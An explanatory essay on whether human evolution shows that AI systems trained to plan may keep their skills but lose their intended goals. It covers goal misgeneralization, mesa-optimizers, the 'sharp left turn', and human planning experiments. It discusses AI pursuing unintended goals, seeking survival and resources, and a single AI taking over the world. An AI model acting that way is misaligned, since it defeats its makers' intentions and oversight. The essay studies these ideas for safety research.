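# Human Planning and Evolved Goals as a Test of Whether Search Keeps Goals Intact in New Environments

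## The argument from human evolution

The argument from human evolution is an attempt to draw a general lesson about minds and their goals from the history of one species. Humans plan by imagining several courses of action, predicting where each would lead and choosing the one whose outcome they like best. But their preferences evolved by natural selection in a world that has mostly gone, and suit the present one only in part. People use contraception, and many eat far more than is good for them, but most also love their children and fear death, as their ancestors must have. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial systems from doing harm, take this mixed record as a warning that a neural network may learn to plan very well in training and still have the wrong goals outside it.

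### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection acts on populations, from outside any single organism. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Over enough generations, those variants become common. No organism has to understand the process for it to work. Biologists call what selection favours "fitness", though they and philosophers dispute whether fitness is a target in any real sense.

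Counting an organism's own offspring is not quite enough. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, so silent monkeys ought to outbreed the callers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how such behaviour can spread. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for helping can gain through the relatives it helps. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

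*rb > c*

Here *c* is the expected number of offspring the helper loses, and *b* is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the two share a given gene through a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a caller loses one expected offspring by calling, and a sibling gains three. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the *c* of 1, so the calling gene spreads. If a cousin gains the three offspring instead, *rb* is 3/8, which is less than *c*, so the gene declines.

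Inclusive fitness is the corresponding measure for an individual. It adds an organism's own reproductive success to its effects on the reproduction of others, with each effect weighted by relatedness. Hamilton also subtracted the part of the organism's own success that came from its neighbours' help, to avoid counting the same offspring twice. Birch (2017) points out in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that the concept works for an individual only if the contributions of different helpers simply add up, which is one reason theorists still argue over it.

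The rule holds in at least one well-studied bird. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) used records from a population near Sheffield, where birds whose own nests have failed often help to feed another pair's chicks. The average helper's relatedness to the brood was 0.16, and each helper added about 0.292 male recruits to the next year's breeding population. The product of these figures, about 0.047, exceeds the helper's own loss of about 0.029.

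No bird does this calculation. Long-tailed tits recognise kin by calls they learned while growing up, and many end up helping birds that are not kin. Animals of other species may help whoever is nearby, which works as long as relatives live close together. Birds also tend to feed whatever young are in their nest, a similar shortcut that cuckoos exploit. The bird is following a proxy, which means it pursues for its own sake something that used to go along with what selection favoured. The argument from human evolution treats our own drives as proxies too. Hunger, lust and love of one's children motivated behaviour that led to surviving descendants in the ancestral environment, meaning the range of past conditions in which selection favoured these drives.

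### Training, and what carries over from it

Engineers shape a neural network by a different outer process, gradient descent. The network turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of adjustable weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. The network has to map the 30,000 numbers in a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A cost function measures the network's error on a set of training pictures. Gradient descent calculates small changes to all the weights at once that would reduce this error, makes those changes, and repeats the procedure many times.

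Low error on the training pictures does not guarantee low error on other pictures. If all the dogs in the training set are white, the rule "white means dog" works on that set but fails on black dogs. Encountering black dogs after this training is an example of distribution shift, a change from the situations that shaped a system to a different kind of situation.

In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but went to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Their skill at reaching a destination carried over to the new levels, which is called capability generalization, but their goal did not carry over in the way the designers meant. The paper also describes a game of keys and chests. In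 training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, even though half the keys were now useless.

This pattern is usually called goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines it as a case where an agent in new situations scores very badly by the goal its designers intended but is still robustly capable when judged by some other goal, which rules out plain incompetence. The paper uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the underlying difficulty, which is that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards, as with "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end".

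### Systems that search

None of this requires the agent to plan, but humans do plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for this. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search, though the person who designed it was one. People search in this sense when they imagine several options, predict the outcomes and rank them. The ranking, or evaluation, determines what the search is for.

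Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If it produces a network that also searches, there are two optimizers and possibly two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer optimizer the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. They call the inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta") and the criterion it uses to rank its options the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever turned out to perform well in training.

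In their example, an agent is trained in a maze where every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. During training, an agent trying to reach doors would earn the same reward as one trying to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the trained agent might reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects.

They also apply the scheme to biology. Evolution is the base optimizer, and its objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive fitness. Plants carry out routines that selection has already filtered, but human brains run their own searches and so produce behaviour that is new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. People mostly do not care how common their genes are, and when they pursue what they do care about, they can do very badly by the standard of inclusive fitness, for example by deciding not to have children.

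Hubinger and colleagues qualify this passage in two footnotes. In one, they write that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. In the other, they say they are assuming that search gives a system enough structure for one to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but they consider it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherence.

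### The five steps

The human case bears directly on that assumption. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness.
2. It produced humans, who are planners. (How well people fit the definition of a planner is open to dispute.)
3. In modern environments, human goals have carried over unevenly. Some still lead to what selection favoured and others do not.
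4. So the ability to search over plans does not secure coherent goals outside the conditions that shaped the planner.
5. The same should hold for neural networks that gradient descent has trained, if they learn to search.

The best-known statements of the argument date from 2022 and emphasize a contrast between skill and goals. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), starts with apes, who ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of inclusive fitness, since they lacked the abstract reasoning to see the connection. Their human descendants can see it, but they did not start basing eating and mating on fitness calculations once they were able to make them. "Instead, they invent condoms", Soares writes, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. A footnote adds that clever people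 are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their pleasure in a meal with an explicit concern for reproduction.

Soares also offers a reason for the contrast. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because those lessons rest on a common logical structure, so capable minds tend to converge on similar ways of thinking. Their goals can still vary, and nothing comparable pushes them towards the goals their makers intended. Soares therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work well far outside their training but their alignment (the fit between their goals and their makers' intentions) fails to keep up.

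Eliezer Yudkowsky makes much the same case in *AGI Ruin*, a list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. MIRI also supported the work of Hubinger and colleagues. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes Soares's post as an elaboration of a point already in Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact and simple criterion does not put that criterion inside the resulting mind, and that humans are the only case we know of in which an outer process produced general intelligence. The explanation is again that training can correct a false belief, because the belief leads to failed predictions, but does not correct a goal that matches the criterion on every training case and departs from it elsewhere.

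Yudkowsky also argues that farming did not break the link between human goals and reproduction. Contraception arrived much later, in a burst of new technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection, and many of the conditions that had maintained the link failed at about the same time. He expects readers to object that gradient descent differs from evolution, for instance because it passes more information into the system it shapes. He replies in *AGI Ruin* that they give too little weight to the one observed case.

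Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the familiar example of birth control to show how human goals have diverged from reproduction, and add that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. But they also think most of what people value on reflection, including justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped serving reproduction alone.

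By 2026 the analogy had become ordinary teaching material. In notes for third- and fourth-year students, which Hanada does not present as original, Hanada introduces mesa-optimizers and then remarks that "a famous example is ourselves". Hanada writes that pleasure, love and curiosity were aligned with leaving more offspring in the environment where humans evolved but no longer are, as contraception and the taste for sweet food show.

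### Faithful and coherent goals

Goals can generalize well to a new environment in two senses. Goal generalization is faithful if the goals still bring about what selection or training favoured them for. A mother who moves from a village to a large city faces traffic and electric sockets instead of snakes and rivers, but her love for her small son still makes her watch over him, and he still grows up. Goal generalization is coherent if the goals still fit together as one consistent ranking of outcomes, whether or not it is the intended ranking. A couple who decide against children because they would rather climb mountains, and who choose their jobs, flat and holidays accordingly, have coherent goals that selection would not have favoured.

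The condom passage and Yudkowsky's account are both about faithfulness, and Yudkowsky explicitly allows that many different sets of goals could each be coherent. The fourth step of the argument, as worded above, is about coherence, however.

Researchers can measure coherence separately. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Some learned one target, others learned a second target after the first. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded over 100 runs per pairing which object it reached first. Their standard of coherence was that a single score per object should account for all the choices, with the probability of preferring A to B given by

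*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score A − score B))

An agent that mostly picked A over B, B over C and C over A would fail the test, because no set of scores fits such a cycle. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the favoured object in the rest. They were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Training did not require this consistency, since the reward depended only on the target object. Agents that had learned two targets in turn still valued features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task, so the rankings did not simply reflect the latest target.

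## What natural selection can be said to have aimed at

Brown and Young could check whether their agents' choices were coherent without considering what training had rewarded, but faithfulness can only be judged against a standard. The first step of the argument names inclusive fitness, but people who disagree about whether humans have stayed faithful often have different standards in mind. Some look at how common a person's genes become in the population. Others count descendants, or ask whether anything of us will last. Still others take each drive separately and ask whether it still has the effect for which selection favoured it. In the ancestral environment these standards would mostly have led to the same conclusion, but they can lead to different conclusions about an ordinary modern family.

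### One couple by four standards

Suppose a couple in a thriving country has two children, uses contraception from then on, and puts a lot of care and money into raising them. Both children grow up healthy and have two children each.

Measured by gene frequency, the couple's success depends on how many children other couples have. A child inherits any given copy of a parent's gene with probability 1/2, so two children carry on average 2 × 1/2 = 1 copy of it, and the couple have exactly replaced their genes. If the average couple raises three children, the average gene copy leaves 1.5 copies, and this couple's share of the gene pool falls to 1/1.5, or two thirds, of what it was. If their descendants also have two children per couple while the average stays at three, the share falls to (2/3)⁵, about 13 per cent, after five generations. If the average is only 1.5 children, the same two children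 increase the couple's share by a third. The couple can also be compared with what they might have done. They could have had several more children, and some sperm donors have hundreds of offspring with very little effort. By that comparison, the couple have passed up most of the offspring they could have had.

Counting descendants does not compare a family with its neighbours. Someone with two children and four grandchildren has a growing family, though a smaller one than they could have had. For a whole country, or the species, the count looks excellent.

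Long-run persistence is an even looser standard. The couple's country, language and way of life may last for centuries, and if persistence is defined broadly enough, their contribution to these counts too.

Taken separately, the couple's drives have had mixed results. Their love for their children has helped both survive, as it did for their ancestors. Their sexual desire has led to two births, but also to many years of sex that had almost no chance of producing a child.

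### Organisms that carry out adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists argued about these standards long before AI researchers did. Around 1990, some anthropologists and biologists were comparing how many offspring people had under different customs to see whether human behaviour maximized fitness. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that they were studying the wrong thing. An adaptation is a feature that selection produced because of its past effects, whereas behaviour is adaptive if it promotes reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it still promotes reproduction.

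Symons also denied that a rule such as "maximize your offspring" could underlie behaviour, comparing it to a chess program that consisted only of the instruction to win. For the same reason, Symons disliked talk of modern behaviour going "off track". A hand with six fingers departs from the design of the species, but that design includes no general striving for fitness, and no designer wished for one, so there is no fitness-maximizing track to leave. Symons added that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could.

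Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that people mistakenly attribute evolution's supposed goal to organisms because they are fond of explaining things by purposes. Selection and the mind are easy to confuse because selection is a feedback process that looks a little like goal-seeking, and some parts of the mind really do seek goals. They illustrate the difference with Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together in small groups later had little sexual interest in one another. In the past, children who grew up together were usually kin, so a mechanism that dampened desire between them prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners. Its past role in preventing inbreeding explains this behavior, so there is no need to invent reasons why it helped reproduction in the kibbutz.

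They also define the ancestral environment separately for each adaptation, as a statistical summary of the conditions that shaped it, not a place or period. A modern city can therefore differ from the conditions that shaped one drive but resemble those that shaped another.

In a footnote to the same paper, Tooby and Cosmides conclude that fitness belongs to genes or to inherited designs, not to individuals. This challenges the idea that a person has a single fitness to maximize. Genes in one body do not all reach the next generation by the same route. Mitochondrial genes, for instance, normally pass only from mother to child. If both of the couple's children are sons, the mother's ordinary genes have replaced themselves, but her line of mitochondrial genes ends with her sons.

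A later sentence of theirs became the slogan for this view: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the reason they gave next, that selection cannot inspect one organism in one situation and fit its behaviour to what that situation requires. Yudkowsky opened a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, with the slogan and applied it to taste buds. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. Taste buds make us want cookies because ancestors who liked sugar and fat, which were scarce, left more descendants. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit the wrong kind of screw, because its purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the tool. Taste buds did not even have a designer;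 they came from a long history of ancestors who ate and reproduced.

None of this refutes the argument from human evolution, and Yudkowsky holds both views. But it changes what "drift" can mean, because people never had fitness as a goal and so cannot have lost it. Their drives stayed much the same while their surroundings changed.

### Is fitness a target or a measure?

A more radical criticism is that natural selection, the outer process, did not aim at fitness either. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants lighter ones. One gene affects colour. It has a light variant and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. At the start, 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all 36 of the first group, three quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. Each moth kept contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

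- Light variant: 120 copies become 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400, a fitness of 45.
- Dark variant: 80 copies become 1,800 + 800 = 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

The light variant has gone from 60 per cent of the copies to 67.5 per cent. The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimizing for fitness. The two fitness figures measure how strongly the breeding favoured one variant over the other. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. Whatever gets selected has the higher fitness by definition, so on this view fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its aim.

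Selection can also reverse which traits it favours. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. Making either takes energy, but while these bacteria are rare they kill their competitors and spread. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that make only the antidote do better. When the toxin has gone, the antidote is a waste too, and strains with neither take over. The population is then defenceless, and the strain with both can invade again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. For example, bushes with trunks can shade out their neighbours until every plant is a tree, putting energy into wood that used to go into fruit.

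Defenders of the analogy answer that training can also be like this. A program that learns Go by playing against itself may earn reward for a tactic until its opponents learn to stop it. Critics reply that winning at Go means the same thing throughout, while the bacteria faced opposite demands. The critics' reply seems weaker to me. The demands on the bacteria reversed, but the same rule held at each stage, and the strains that spread were those that left more copies than their rivals. The rule also helps biologists make predictions. They can use Hamilton's inequality to predict which kinds of helping can spread before they know how a bird recognizes its kin, and the long-tailed tits behaved as predicted.

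The critics have a stronger case about which motives selection gave people. It favoured sexual desire, care for children, jealousy and many other motives rather than one explicit goal, and people still have these motives. Even contraception may be less of a break with the past than it looks, since some foraging societies limited their families by killing or neglecting newborns. Others have pointed out that this is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. If people have always weighed children against other desires, a couple who stop at two are still doing so.

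The argument from evolution has a weak and a strong version, which get confused here. The weak version is that drives can have different effects in a new environment, and nobody knows in advance how different. Critics of the argument mostly accept this. The strong version is that humans have departed drastically from what selection favoured, so we should expect a capable AI to depart catastrophically from its training by default. This holds only if selection pushed consistently towards one thing and modern behaviour is very far from it. If selection was mixed, our mixed behaviour may just reflect that.

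Some defenders say they only ever needed the weak version, because drives for abstract ends such as knowledge or justice leave the choice of action to reasoning. Critics, by contrast, think an AI trained steadily towards one goal might keep to it better than humans have kept to theirs, because it would have no competing drives.

### Doing well by existing

If selection had no single target, the broadest thing it might be said to favour is existence. The things we find around us are those that arise easily, last or copy themselves, whether they are genes, ideas, tools or rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By this standard humanity is doing very well. It might spread to other stars, which very few kinds of creature could do, though it got this far on crude urges suited to life 200,000 years ago.

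The standard reply is that selection among organisms rewards relative success. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, makes this plain:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is an individual's value for some trait, *w* is its number of offspring, Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between the individual and its offspring, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. Every *w* is divided by the average, so the trait changes by the same amount if everyone has twice or half as many offspring. The formula has no term for whether the population survives, and selection can spread a trait that is driving its carriers to extinction.

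Human survival is also little reason for comfort about AI, because staying alive and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Creatures with all sorts of goals would try to do both. If an AI turned out to be very good at surviving, that would be no sign that it wanted what its makers wanted.

### The case from human numbers

Jacob Cannell's standard is narrower, and it favours humans just as clearly. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* uses the number of copies of human genes as a rough measure of what evolution optimizes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. A brain that could pursue its own ends might have reduced that score to zero, but human brains raised it instead. In Cannell's view, the complaint that individual people do not calculate their fitness concerns only a detail of a design that works.

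Cannell concedes that we could hardly have found ourselves in a species that had died out, so our own survival is weak evidence. The argument therefore depends more on the absence of ruins from other species that became too intelligent to reproduce. But we know of no other species that reached human levels of technology, so the absence of ruins is little evidence of how often such species fail.

Readers of the post objected that evolution does not maximize the number of gene copies. For example, gene A might give its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, while each copy slightly reduces the offspring of everyone in the species. Gene B might do the reverse. A would spread until every member of the species carried it, even if the species then died out, and B would disappear. Selection comes close to favouring sheer numbers only while a species still has room to grow.

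Another reader answered that relative frequency gives absurd results too, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. Cannell replies that the exact measure does not matter, because humans have not failed on any reasonable one. Cannell adds that selection also acts on groups and species, and can hold back genes like A. The objectors think selection between groups is far weaker than selection within them. They add that if we take whatever a search produced to have been its aim, no search can ever fail.

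I think the objectors are right about what selection promotes. Cannell's measure usefully shows how the species fared once it had capable planners in it, but it cannot show that the planners' drives work as they used to. Tooby and Cosmides had explained why more than thirty years earlier. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so on average people must have been reproducing very successfully. (In Symons's paper, Tooby likewise concedes that people since the start of farming cannot have been behaving too maladaptively.) But better food production and medicine account for nearly all of this growth, and perhaps all of it. A few mechanisms working extremely well can hide the failure of many others. We can therefore learn about farms and hospitals from our couple's thriving country, but very little about what the couple's sexual desire now does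 for their genes.

The other answer to Cannell concerns motives. If someone offered to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as widely as possible, you would almost certainly be horrified, as would almost everyone, whereas a true maximizer of inclusive fitness would gladly accept. And if your children could move to bodies without DNA, you would probably go on loving them and might not feel that much had been lost. Caring about one's children and caring about one's genes have led to similar actions so far only because nobody has had the power to separate the two.

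This reply separates the claim that people trade fitness off against other things, which should be uncontroversial, from the much more debatable claim that a powerful AI would make a bad future if it cared about human good only as much as we care about fitness. The size of the human population is evidence about the second claim only if the future continues to resemble the past. An objector can say that if humanity settled the galaxy, it would spread its genes further than any other animal could, whatever its motives. Cannell, who pursued the dispute in a dialogue called *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, accepts that the comparison with a whole species would fail if a single AI could suddenly take over the world. That AI would be more like one medieval person who gained powerful magic, and nobody could predict what that person would do from the success of the species.

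### A history that fits many aims

The children without DNA are a problem for every standard so far. Up to now, everything that selection has rewarded in animals has been made of DNA. We would expect that history if selection scored genes by their copies in actual DNA molecules, but also if it counted accurate computer simulations of DNA, or any other material that did the same job. These rules, and endless others like them, agree about the whole of the past. But if our descendants replace their DNA with something else, the change will be a great success under some of these rules and score zero under others.

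The training record in CoinRun was also ambiguous, since it fit both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, but the designers could say they had meant the coin. Nobody meant anything by natural selection, so there is no fact about which way of extending its record to new environments is correct. A writer who prefers one has to show that it more closely matches how people will train AI, not just that it sounds reasonable.

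One response is to stop looking for the true aim and ask only which behaviours selection or training reinforced. By this standard, the CoinRun agent was consistent, since it had always run to the right and kept doing so. This is a useful discipline, but it is hard to say what would count as a failure under it, and it does not help a designer who wanted the agent to get the coin.

### What is left of the first step

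Gene frequency supports the first step best, as long as it means which gene variants spread relative to their rivals, and not a quantity that each person ought to maximize. People fall far short of what they could achieve by this standard, but they were never trying to achieve it, so the shortfall does not show that a goal changed.

If the standard is descendants, the step is wrong as a general account of selection, as gene A shows, and humans look like a success. Using persistence as the standard leaves the step with almost no content, because everything that still exists meets that standard.

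If the standard is the function of each drive, "natural selection favoured inclusive fitness" is shorthand for a long list of separate effects, each favoured under its own past conditions. This is enough for the weak version of the argument, whose claim that human goals have carried over unevenly can then be checked drive by drive. The strong version says that humans broke away from a single goal, and this standard does not provide one. The couple's love for their children still keeps the children alive, but their sexual desire now seldom leads to a birth, and combining these two results into one measure would require going back to counting genes.

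## In what sense humans are planners

The couple who stopped at two children probably talked it over first. They imagined life with a third child in the flat, thought about money and sleep, and compared that life with the one they had. The second step of the argument from human evolution depends on people being able to plan like this. But they also act without planning, as when they blink at something flying towards them or reach for the light switch when they know the bulb has gone. If nearly all human behaviour were this automatic, we could learn little about the goals of planners from our failure to do what selection favoured.

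### Reflexes, habits and plans

A reflex, such as a blink, links a stimulus directly to a response without learning. A habit forms through repetition, as an action that has been rewarded in a situation becomes more likely in that situation. A planner uses a model of the world, meaning stored knowledge of what leads to what, to predict outcomes and then ranks them.

Habit and planning often produce the same behaviour. A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, or because pressing has produced food in that box before. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains how psychologists tell these apart by making the food less desirable, a method called outcome devaluation. Experimenters first train the rat to press for pellets. Then, away from the lever, they feed it pellets until it is full, or make it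 feel sick after eating them. They then let it press again but deliver no pellets, so that it cannot learn from the results. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food. After very long training they keep pressing, which is how researchers identify a habit.

Long training does not always have this effect. In one experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food after eating their fill of it, but they pulled a chain less. Rats given a choice between two actions during training can also stay flexible, however long the training lasts.

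People pass the same test. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions that earned different foods. After eating one food until they wanted no more, they chose the action for that food less often when neither action produced anything any longer.

Experimenters have found it much harder to make people fail. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported, from a study of only 31 people, that those with three days of training kept pressing for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, while those with one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through extra training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students practiced pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, for either 6 or 99 trials. After the experimenters disconnected the shocks to one wrist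 and told the students, those with more practice were no more likely to keep protecting the safe wrist.

In another of the five experiments, one group pressed keys for popcorn and M&Ms for one day, averaging about 2,100 presses, and another did so for three days, averaging about 11,400. They then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough, and both groups pressed less for it. In a faster test afterwards, with 27 trials for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

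Some people in such experiments do keep pressing, but not necessarily from habit, since they may be bored or want the food for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, therefore used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Most of their 107 students adjusted their behavior, whether they had trained for one day or three, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

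People do still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people fell back on a practised response when they had to respond very quickly, but chose correctly when they had more time. Three days is also a short time for forming a habit, which took 66 days on average in one diary study of everyday life. Still, the experiments show that people with a moment to think can usually act on what they want now, even after doing something else thousands of times.

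### Planning and repetition in the same choice

Devaluation tests a single change in what a reward is worth. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that tests for planning on every turn. The player first chooses between two options. One leads to pair A of further options 70 per cent of the time and to pair B 30 per cent of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. The player then chooses from the pair that comes up and either wins money or does not. The chances of winning drift slowly throughout the game, so the player has to keep learning.

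Suppose option A leads to a green pair 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. A player chooses A, gets the blue pair, and wins. Someone who just repeats winning choices will choose A again. A planner will reason that blue now looks better and that B is the more likely way to reach it. If the win raises the planner's estimate of blue by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the planner becomes more likely to switch to B.

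| Previous turn | Repeating what paid off | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | Choose the same option | Choose the same option |
| Unusual pair, win | Choose the same option | Switch |
| Usual pair, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual pair, no win | Switch | Choose the same option |

The 17 participants, who each played 201 turns, showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of a first choice was a weighted average:

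*Q* = *w* × *Q*(planning) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*(repetition)

The median *w* was 0.39. Models with both parts generally explained the choices better than models with only one.

The 39 per cent figure is a weight in a model of one game, not the share of their behaviour that people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version of this game gave players little incentive to plan. The other 61 per cent does not measure habit either. De Wit and colleagues cite later studies in which people with a higher planning weight adjusted better to devalued rewards, but the repetition part of the model did not predict who would fail to adjust.

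Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected a mixture of the repetition values and the planning values, although the researchers had expected it to follow only the repetition values. The activity reflected the planning values more strongly in players whose choices showed more planning. This is some evidence that the brain combines the two kinds of value rather than just switching between separate systems.

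### How far ahead people look

The game with the Tibetan characters is only two steps deep, so nobody can plan further than that. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a board game that allows much deeper planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

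They modelled a player's thinking as a search in four steps.

1. Score the current position quickly by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and giving each feature a weight.
2. Imagine the promising moves and score the positions they would lead to, ignoring moves that score badly.
3. Take the most promising line so far, imagine the opponent's best replies, and revise the scores.
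4. Repeat until the search stops, then play the best move found.

The model also includes random noise and lapses of attention, in which it overlooks some features. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it to each of 40 people and used it to predict moves left out of the fitting. It predicted 40.8 per cent of them exactly, far better than picking an empty square at random. Versions without the tree of imagined moves did worse. In a separate experiment with ten people, players also tended to look at the squares that the model considered.

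Planning depth here means the length of the best line of play in the tree, counting both players' moves. The estimates were 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players themselves report. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. The later moves in a line are only loosely planned, and the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell.

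The changes in depth are easier to trust than the exact depth. Over five sessions, thirty people came to plan more deeply and overlook less, and their rating rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The players' feature weights did not improve. Players also planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they did not win more, apparently because they overlooked more features.

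People also seem to adjust how far ahead they look. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. For each required depth, a model that looked exactly that far ahead best matched their first plans. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that when a game is new to them, people use a much shallower search, with a simpler way of scoring positions than the expert model uses.

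These depths are measured in steps, not time. A person who pays into a pension may be planning forty years ahead, but in only two or three steps. The board game shows that people can build and compare chains of imagined actions, and that they do so within narrow limits.

### Where the ranking comes from

In a board game, the rules determine what counts as winning, and the player's feature weights only give a quick estimate of who is ahead. Most of life has no such rules. The snack experiments suggest one other source of what counts as a good outcome, since eating a bowl of popcorn lowered popcorn's rank without teaching people anything new about the keys.

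The people may at least have learned, while eating, that popcorn was no longer pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ruled out this kind of learning in rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage with a distinctive sound, a tube delivered a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

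Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt, a condition they had never been in. When the salt lever appeared again the next day, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They had not tasted the salt in their new condition, so they had only ever found it disgusting. They behaved towards the other two levers much as before, so the injections had not just made them keener on levers. Days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, their attraction to the salt lever had largely gone.

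Robinson and Berridge describe the change with this equation:

*V* = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*(next)

Here *V* is how attractive the cue is now, *r* is the value learned in the past, *κ* (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. In the rat's normal state *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is 0 and the learned value stays unchanged. Leaving out the last term, if *r* is −2 and a shortage of salt raises log *κ* to 5, *V* rises from −2 to 3 with no new learning. A theory in which attraction depends only on past rewards predicts that the rat will keep avoiding the lever until it has tasted the salt again and liked it.

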